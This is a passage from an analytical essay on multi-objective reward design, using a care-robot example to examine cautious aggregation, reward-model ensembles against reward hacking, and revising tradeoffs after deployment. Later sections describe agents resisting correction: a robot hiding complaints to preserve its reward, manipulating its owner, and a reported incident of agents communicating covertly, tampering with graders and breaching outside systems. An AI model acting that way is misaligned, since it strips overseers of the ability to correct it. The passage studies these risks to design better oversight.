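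Forecasts also average over possible outcomes. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 5 and otherwise changes nothing. Its forecast is −0.5, which SFELLA turns into −0.65. A certain loss of 1 becomes −1.72, so an agent choosing between the two takes the gamble. If the designer applied the curve to each outcome before averaging, the gamble would score −14.74 and the agent would take the certain loss. An agent that applies SFELLA to forecasts can be cautious about expected losses while accepting a small risk of a large loss.

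### Where losses begin

SFELLA treats values above and below zero very differently, so the designer must decide where zero is. Suppose she scores both of the care robot's objectives out of 10 and sets zero for autonomy at the bottom of its scale. She then subtracts a chosen level from the compliance score, so that any score below that level counts as a loss.

| Compliance level that counts as zero | a1 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a2 | Action selected |
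|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.19 | a2 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 2.48 | 3.01 | 3.11 | 3.09 | a5 |
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 1.91 | 0.30 | −3.99 | a4 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | −4.37 | −16.69 | a3 |
| 9.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 | −4.88 | −30.10 | −86.62 | a1 |

By moving this one number, she can make the robot choose any of its five actions. A plain sum would select a2 every time.

A zero point may still be easier to justify than a weight. A doctor might know that a treatment stops working when the patient takes fewer than 70% of the doses. Smith and colleagues point out that some measures have a natural zero, such as no harm done, or a natural target, such as the right temperature. Autonomy has no such point, so the designer would have to decide how much freedom a patient can lose before it counts as a loss.

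Designers can also get a natural zero wrong. SEBA assumes that the alignment score is never above zero, because nothing is better than no violations. But in the test environments, the reward measured changes in the number of violations, so it could be positive when the agent repaired damage. SEBA did worse than the plain sum, and the researchers found the mismatch only when they looked into why.

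*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a recent paper on language models, proposes a "soft conjunction" that accounts for how far each reward falls short, how much it fluctuates and how fast it is improving. Measuring a shortfall requires a target, so here too developers still have to set one for each reward.

### When doing nothing scores best

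Smith and colleagues want zero to represent the result of taking no action, so that the agent can tell whether acting is better than not acting. With a strict maximin rule, this baseline can stop the agent from doing anything. Suppose a patient without the robot's help would have compliance of 0.55 and autonomy of 0.80. Action a2 would raise autonomy by 0.20 but lower compliance by 0.05, and the other four actions would reduce autonomy. Doing nothing changes neither score, so its lowest change is 0. Every other action's lowest change is negative, so maximin selects doing nothing, even though an owner who values the two objectives equally would prefer a2.

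Adding objectives makes this more likely. If an action has an independent 20% chance of harming each objective, it has an 11% chance of harming none of ten objectives and a 1% chance of harming none of twenty. The workshop paper argues that a soft rule would allow more action than strict maximin without adding much risk.

The thresholded agent in Breakable Bottles had a similar problem. When it held two bottles, any step towards the goal risked dropping one, so it sometimes stopped making progress. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its cautious rule blocks the action that maximizes a plain sum of the objectives and the agent has no other usable plan.

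Inaction is safe only if the situation is safe without the agent. Suppose a confused patient refuses insulin and a robot can give it only against his wishes. If the designer measures losses from what happens when the robot does nothing, leaving him without insulin counts as no loss, even if it kills him. If the designer instead measures losses from the patient getting the dose he needs, doing nothing counts as a serious loss, and the robot has to compare it with the loss of autonomy. A cautious robot could then give the insulin, but somebody would have to decide how bad each loss is.

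### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

Developers also use worst-case rules for a single objective. They train several reward models to predict the same human judgements, then use the lowest score or subtract a penalty from the average when the models disagree. All the scores estimate the same quantity, so the developers are guarding against measurement errors rather than choosing a tradeoff between objectives.

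Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarise early studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that such groups of models often reduce reward hacking. These groups helped more when their models already differed before developers fine-tuned them to give rewards. But Eisenstein and colleagues found some failures that every model in a group shared.

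Shared errors survive because they raise every score. Suppose each model's score is

true quality + shared error + individual error.

The lowest score still contains the whole shared error, and the models' disagreement comes only from their individual errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, because a better answer scored without that error would get the same scores.

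A worst-case rule can favor a worse robot even more than averaging does. Suppose an honest care robot has a true quality of 0.60, and three models score it at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75. A second robot hides medicine in food and has a true quality of 0.20, but all three models count empty pill cups and score it at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The second robot leads by 0.30 on the average score, and its lead grows to 0.40 on the lowest score because its scores vary less.

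Adding models has a limited effect when their errors are related. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance for one model. With a correlation of 0.5, five models remove 40% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

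They also compared ways of combining five models' scores, using each to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, while the plain average did so for 12 and perfect selection would have done so for 44. These results give no reason to prefer the cautious rules to the average, though the test could have missed a modest advantage because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

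*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell. The paper suggests that the model had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

Other researchers add caution in different ways. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy that is being trained to earn high ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when selecting the highest-scoring of several answers drafted by a language model. The paper proves that this helps in a simplified setting, which it does not present as a realistic model of language or rewards.

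Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces rewards where the agent's value estimates or its human annotators disagree. She reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in experiments with simulated annotators. Her method assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where there is disagreement, but it can also be badly wrong where the estimates or annotators share an error.

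### When caution limits the damage

A cautious rule can protect an owner from the worst results of a wrong tradeoff, but it may not choose the best action for her. Suppose an engineer guesses weights of 0.8 for compliance and 0.2 for autonomy, so the robot picks a1. An owner who cares only about autonomy gets nothing. With maximin and both objectives scored out of 1, the robot picks a5 and she gets 0.65, which is still less than she would get from her best action. An owner who values the two objectives equally gets 0.625 from a5 but would get 0.75 from a2.

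This protection depends on the units. If the engineer scores autonomy out of 10, maximin selects a3, and the owner who cares only about autonomy gets just 0.10 on the original scale.

SFELLA is less sensitive to the size of gains. With the zero for compliance at 7 out of 10, the robot picks a4, and it still picks a4 if the engineer scores autonomy out of 100 or 1,000. But if she scores compliance out of 100 and moves its zero to 70, the robot switches to a3. A designer can therefore be quite wrong about how much to reward gains above zero, but she has to be more careful about how steeply to penalize losses.

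A cautious rule can limit the damage from a wrong tradeoff only if the objectives measure what people care about and someone can say where harm begins on each objective and how fast it grows. At least one available option must also be tolerable on every objective. The designer can treat inaction as that option only if inaction is safe.

These conditions are realistic for a drug with a known toxic dose and a safe alternative, but not for a hospital with one free bed and two patients who will die without it. Every option in the hospital involves a terrible loss, so a rule that avoids terrible losses can't determine which patient should get the bed.

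## Keeping tradeoffs open to revision after deployment

Designers can also assume that their first tradeoff will be wrong and make it easy to change. The owner's ability to correct the care robot once she sees what it does then matters more than whether an engineer guessed the right threshold. Even if people picked the first policy from a menu, they can choose a different one later.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

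In their response to Silver, Vamplew and colleagues describe a cycle for revising tradeoffs after deployment, taken from Hayes and colleagues. The agent learns a set of policies suited to different rules for combining objectives. It then follows one of them, and an overseer reviews the results after an incident or at a regular inspection. The right correction depends on what the review finds.

| Finding | Correction | Care robot |
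|---|---|---|
| Wrong tradeoff | Select another policy | Raise the threshold on autonomy |
| Poor forecast | Train further on the same objectives | Learn how many doses the patient really takes under a4 |
| Missing objective | Change the model, then train again | Add a score for privacy |

Suppose the owner has set the autonomy threshold to 0.10, so the robot picks a3. The patient complains that he has almost no say, and the owner raises the threshold to 0.35. The robot switches to a4, which raises autonomy from 0.10 to 0.35 and lowers compliance from 0.90 to 0.75. It needs no retraining because it already had forecasts for both actions. Vamplew and colleagues point out in their 2024 overview that an agent with a single reward would have to train again.

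Adding privacy as an objective takes more work. Suppose a4 involves filming the patient all day, and another policy could achieve (0.74, 0.35) without a camera. Action a4 dominates that policy on the two original objectives, so an algorithm that keeps only Pareto-optimal policies would have discarded it. Engineers can measure how private the five remaining actions are, but the camera-free policy they want is no longer among them, so the robot has to learn it.

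A review comes after the event, so for tradeoffs unlike any in training, Vamplew and colleagues want the agent to estimate its uncertainty about what people want and hand over the decision when that uncertainty is too high. For example, the automated factory with the loose parrot would call a responsible person if there was time.

The care robot can calculate whether to ask the household for the true compliance weight. Suppose it considers every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely. Without asking, it should pick a1, which scores 0.70 on average. If it asks and learns the true weight, it can switch to a2 whenever the weight is below 2/3, which raises its average score to about 0.752. It should therefore ask if the burden of the interruption is less than 0.052 on the same scale, and somebody has to set the value of that burden. If the robot considers only weights from 0.7 to 0.9 possible,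 the answer can't change its choice, so it won't ask, even if the true weight is below 2/3 and a2 would be better.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

Many systems train one network for all tradeoffs instead of storing a policy for each. The network learns π(a | s, w), the probability of taking action a in situation s when the objectives have weights w. The algorithm usually draws new random weights for each training run, estimates the value of each objective separately and uses the weights to combine the estimates when it updates the policy. A user can then change the weights at any time, even in the middle of a task.

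*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) steers a humanoid robot in this way. *PCHC* (2026) does too, but it keeps the rewards for essential parts of the task outside the adjustable weights, so a user can't turn them down. With this approach, designers decide which parts of a tradeoff users can revise.

A control for the weights is useless if it doesn't change what the agent does. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* shows that the usual measures can miss this fault. One such measure, expected utility, pools all the results an agent has produced, takes the best one for each weighting and averages the scores. Suppose a care robot tosses a coin to choose between a1 and a2, whatever weight its owner enters. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.83, the same as for a robot that always picks the better action for the entered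 weight, but its owner gets only 0.625 on average. A robot that always picks the worse action also has an expected utility of 0.83, but its owner gets 0.42 on average.

The paper proposes using a rank correlation to check whether raising an objective's weight raises the agent's result on that objective. The correlation would be close to zero for the robot that tosses a coin and negative for the one that does the opposite of what its owner wants.

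Training also limits how far people can revise the weights. Normally, data gathered under one set of weights is used to train the policy for those weights only. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels the data with other weights so the algorithm can reuse it. But *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where relabelling narrows the range of weights used in training. A simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, and the algorithm replaces every weighting requested in that run with the narrow tradeoff the robot achieved.

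*Which Preferences to Train On?* cites earlier work in which language models that received their weights in the prompt were easier to steer when the training weights came from a narrower range. Designers therefore have to guess how far people will want to move the weights later. With a weighted sum, some revisions, such as a change from a1 to a4, are also impossible whatever the weights.

In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network makes the revisions. The researchers train a four-legged robot's main policy, freeze it, and then train a "weight adjuster" that changes the weights as conditions change. To discourage abrupt changes, they add the penalty

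λ‖w_t − w_(t−1)‖²,

where w_t is the new list of weights, w_(t−1) is the previous one and λ lies between 0.02 and 0.5. The adjuster can respond while the robot is walking, which a person could hardly do. However, it changes the weights to serve the goal of its own training, so it can't tell the designers that they chose the wrong goal. They also had to set λ, which determines how readily the tradeoff changes.

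### A robot that apologises and changes its thresholds

In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) tested revision during use in a simulated living room. A robot had to collect rubbish and return home. In both room layouts, it could not finish without either pushing a table out of place or running over a cat's tail.

The robot trained for 4,000 runs under eight combinations of thresholds. The researchers then switched off learning, so any improvement had to come from policies the robot had already learned. When a simulated user became upset, the robot identified which objective had just gone wrong, apologised and gave that objective a stricter threshold.

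In the second layout, the robot usually disturbed the cat rather than displace the table. When users cared only about the cat, the robot stopped disturbing it after an apology in nearly all trials, but then displaced the table. This is the kind of correction promised in the fourth reply.

Users who cared about the table in the first layout also tended to get what they wanted, but often because the robot stopped doing its job. When it started with thresholds that demanded prompt work, the share of trials in which it finished its task fell by 70 percentage points. It had never learned a quick route that spared the table, so in some trials it repeated a useless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues think a robot should abandon its task when the harm would be serious.

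The method failed users in the second layout who cared about both the table and the cat. The stricter thresholds produced the same policy again, so the robot disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 runs. It scored 99% on apology accuracy, but identifying the problem didn't give it a better policy.

All the users were simulated. The robot could always see when they were upset, and only its own behaviour ever upset them. A real patient might be angry because the medicine tastes bad, and a robot that thought he was angry because it hadn't respected his autonomy would change the wrong threshold. Harland and colleagues note that their agent also ignores useful evidence from times when the same thing happened and the user didn't mind.

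Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, turn the idea into a general design, which they do not test. The agent observes a user's face and voice and reviews its own behaviour, so the user needn't give explicit feedback. One formula they suggest for the change in a user's preference on objective i is

Δᵢ = αᵢζ(observed rewardᵢ − ideal rewardᵢ) − τᵢ,

where ζ measures the user's reaction, αᵢ scales the response and τᵢ is a threshold for making a change. Designers would have to choose or estimate an ideal reward, a scale and a threshold for every objective before the agent could correct anything. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must misbehave before it can correct itself, that its corrections will be one step behind the user, and that reviewing itself may hide problems.

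### When repeated updates make up for missing objectives

Changing a threshold does not protect an objective that the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an optimiser that converges drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. They also proved that optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the physically possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

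The loss may not begin immediately. In their recommendation system, the designer values the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. The system's reward counts only revenue and engagement, and it starts with little of either but with high diversity and well-being. If it keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being, its results change as follows.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
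|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete reward is a good guide until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who intervened at that point would keep the whole gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when a series of such interventions succeeds. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

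(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the person's utility, C is the function that limits what is possible, and sᵢ is the attribute's level. It measures how much utility a little more of the attribute adds, relative to the resources it uses. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue and engagement start at 1/2 and the other two at 1/14. If the reward includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then close to the starting state every gain in reward is also a gain in utility. The person can repeat this step from each new state, as long as three conditions hold:

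1. The robot is efficient, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for an included one.
2. It changes the world slowly enough that the person can update the reward before it stops being a good guide.
3. It doesn't hinder the update.

Without the first condition, a robot might destroy 100 units of diversity to gain 0.01 of revenue, and only switching it off immediately would guarantee against a loss. The second condition limits how fast the robot may optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the work among proposals for limiting optimisation power.

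The theorem also assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world and knows which attributes matter most in it. Each new reward uses her true utility for the attributes it includes, so the tradeoffs among those attributes are already right. The result therefore shows that repeated updates can make up for omitted attributes, but it doesn't show that people will correct a wrong weight, and it doesn't apply to attributes that nobody notices.

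Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that can leave all omitted attributes unchanged. In their model, combining this ability with repeated updates leads to the best possible state rather than just an improvement. But they expect it to be hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance or verify every outcome, and writing everything down would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

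Economists have found that it can be better to leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate it when the parties know more. The owner of a care robot could similarly set a threshold for one month and then revise it, because she can't yet know how the patient will respond to treatment. This is a good argument for the fourth reply, since it makes revision part of the specification instead of a repair.

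But the first contract influences the second. An employee whose contract favours him has to be paid to give it up, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that advanced AI systems might similarly have to be "bought out" of their original rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why human contracts work as well as they do between renegotiations. A worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that a court, her employer or her own conscience would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need agents that can consult such outside norms. Consulting norms would fill some gaps in the reward before anyone reviews the robot, but norms depend on context. If the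 boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, people may not care about the vase.

### Late, missing and misleading feedback

Revision limits a loss only if the loss grows with time. Suppose the owner gives compliance and autonomy equal weights, and the robot performs a1 when she would prefer a2. She loses 0.25 each day, or 1.75 if she corrects it after a week and about 91 if she corrects it after a year. Frequent reviews would greatly reduce that loss, but they would not help a patient who suffered a permanent injury on the first day. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but users had already received flattering answers.

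Other harms go unnoticed. A patient who has given up protesting may look content to a robot that watches his face, and people can't complain about a camera they don't know about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get the decision carried out. An owner who can change the threshold at any time but learns about the robot's behaviour only from the robot has mostly formal authority.

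Feedback can also teach the wrong tradeoff. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agents learn from experience how often each choice earns a reward. Where people reward appropriate conduct, the agents come to share people's tradeoffs, but a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach them bad ones just as effectively.

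Later training can undo what an agent has learned. Consider a simple learner that chooses between following a conduct rule and pursuing only the task, with probabilities proportional to the rewards counted for each choice. Both counts start at one. If people then reward following the rule 98 times, the learner follows it with probability 99/100. After ten rounds of training that reward only the task, the probability falls to 99/110, or 0.90, and after 98 rounds it is 0.50. If people had rewarded following the rule 980 times, ten such rounds would lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.989.

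The more experience a learner has, the harder its tradeoffs are to change, whether they are good or bad. If people discover that they taught the wrong rule, a learner with a long history will need far more examples to change than one with a short history. A fixed prohibition is the extreme case because, as Brennan and colleagues point out, later experience can't undo it, even if it was a mistake. Designers who want tradeoffs to stay open to revision must therefore decide how much evidence should change them.

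### Reasons to resist or steer a revision

Suppose a robot maximises its total score over 100 days with a weight of 0.7 on compliance, and its owner plans to lower the weight to 0.5 after day 10, which would make the robot switch from a1 to a2. Under the current weights, a1 is worth 0.70 a day and a2 is worth 0.65, so the revision would lower the robot's total score by 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. If the robot can foresee the revision and prevent it by hiding the patient's complaints, it gains from doing so as long as the hiding itself lowers its score by less than 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same possibility, in which a robot withholds information from people to preserve its first reward.

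The designer could instead score each day by that day's weights. This removes the robot's reason to keep the old weights but gives it a reason to influence the new ones. The best available score is 0.667 when the weight on compliance is 2/3, and 1 when the weight is 0 or 1. The robot would therefore gain by persuading its owner to care about only one objective.

Another option is to compensate the robot when the owner changes the weights. If it received exactly 4.5, it would gain nothing by preventing the change. If it received more, it would gain by provoking revisions, and if it received less, it would still gain by preventing them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that earlier researchers were not optimistic about building powerful systems that neither resist nor manipulate changes to their rewards.

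These calculations apply only to an agent that can predict a revision and affect it. A simple care robot that trained without reviews and no longer learns has had no chance to discover that hiding complaints works to its advantage. The danger grows with the agent's abilities. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might be motivated to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, though they still think attempting oversight is better than not attempting it.

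### The weight on openness to revision

Designers could make openness to revision another objective, but the reward it needs depends on how much time remains after the review. The robot could receive a reward v for leaving its owner's review alone. In the example, v has to be greater than 4.5 if 90 days remain after the review and greater than 49.5 if 990 days remain, so a value of 10 would work in the first case and fail in the second. Brennan and colleagues find a similar problem with fixed weights in their model. As the value of completing a task rises, an agent eventually chooses the task almost every time, even where people never reward that choice.

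The designer therefore has to guess a weight again, this time v, for situations she hasn't seen. A mistake in v is worse than a mistake in the other weights, because it may stop her from correcting any of them.

She could put openness first in a priority order, so that no gain in compliance or autonomy could outweigh it. But then the robot would neglect the patient for the smallest improvement in openness. For example, it would stand next to the telephone all day if that raised its chance of reaching its owner from 99.0% to 99.1%. A threshold of 99% would let it go back to work, but somebody would have to choose the threshold. The measure of openness could also be flawed. If the robot earned a reward for each revision it accepted, it could earn more by behaving badly so that it was corrected often.

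The designer must also decide whether people can revise v. If they can, a careless or malicious change to zero could remove the robot's reason to accept any later correction. Otherwise, at least one tradeoff can't be revised after deployment.

Uncertainty about the weights offers a way to do without v. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent that has to estimate its true reward may value human input. The robot that considered every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely had a reason to ask its owner, because the answer was worth 0.052 on average. When it considered only weights from 0.7 to 0.9, it no longer had a reason to ask. The designer has to decide which weights the robot should consider possible and how much it should trust its owner's answers, and an error in either can prevent revision just as a low v can.

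### Controls outside the agent's objectives

The difficulty with v arises because the agent weighs revision against its other objectives. People can avoid it by changing the tradeoff through a control that is not part of the agent's score. When the owner raises the autonomy threshold from 0.10 to 0.35, the action-selection program uses the new number, and the robot's next action changes. The robot gets no reward for accepting the change, so nobody has to decide how much accepting it should count. The thresholds in *AI apology* were settings of this kind, but the robot's own program adjusted them.

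This ends the regress only if the agent can't act on the control or on the people who use it. Brennan and colleagues recount an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI placed about 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments to test their cybersecurity skills. The agents found a package registry they could all reach and used it to exchange messages, and about 700 later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that many of the agents' actions were attempts to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour, and the investigators also recorded refusals and restraint. But the incident shows that an agent may be able to reach systems outside its assigned task.

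For the care robot, engineers could keep the threshold on a separate device that the robot can't write to. They could also give the owner records from a locked medicine dispenser, so that she doesn't have to rely on the robot's reports. These measures would give her more real authority, though the robot might still influence her decisions if it can talk to her.

People also have to agree on who may use the control. This is another tradeoff, between correcting mistakes quickly and preventing bad corrections, but the robot doesn't need a number for it. If the doctor and the patient must both approve a new threshold, the patient can't lower his own compliance while he is confused, but he also can't get his freedom back when he recovers unless the doctor agrees.
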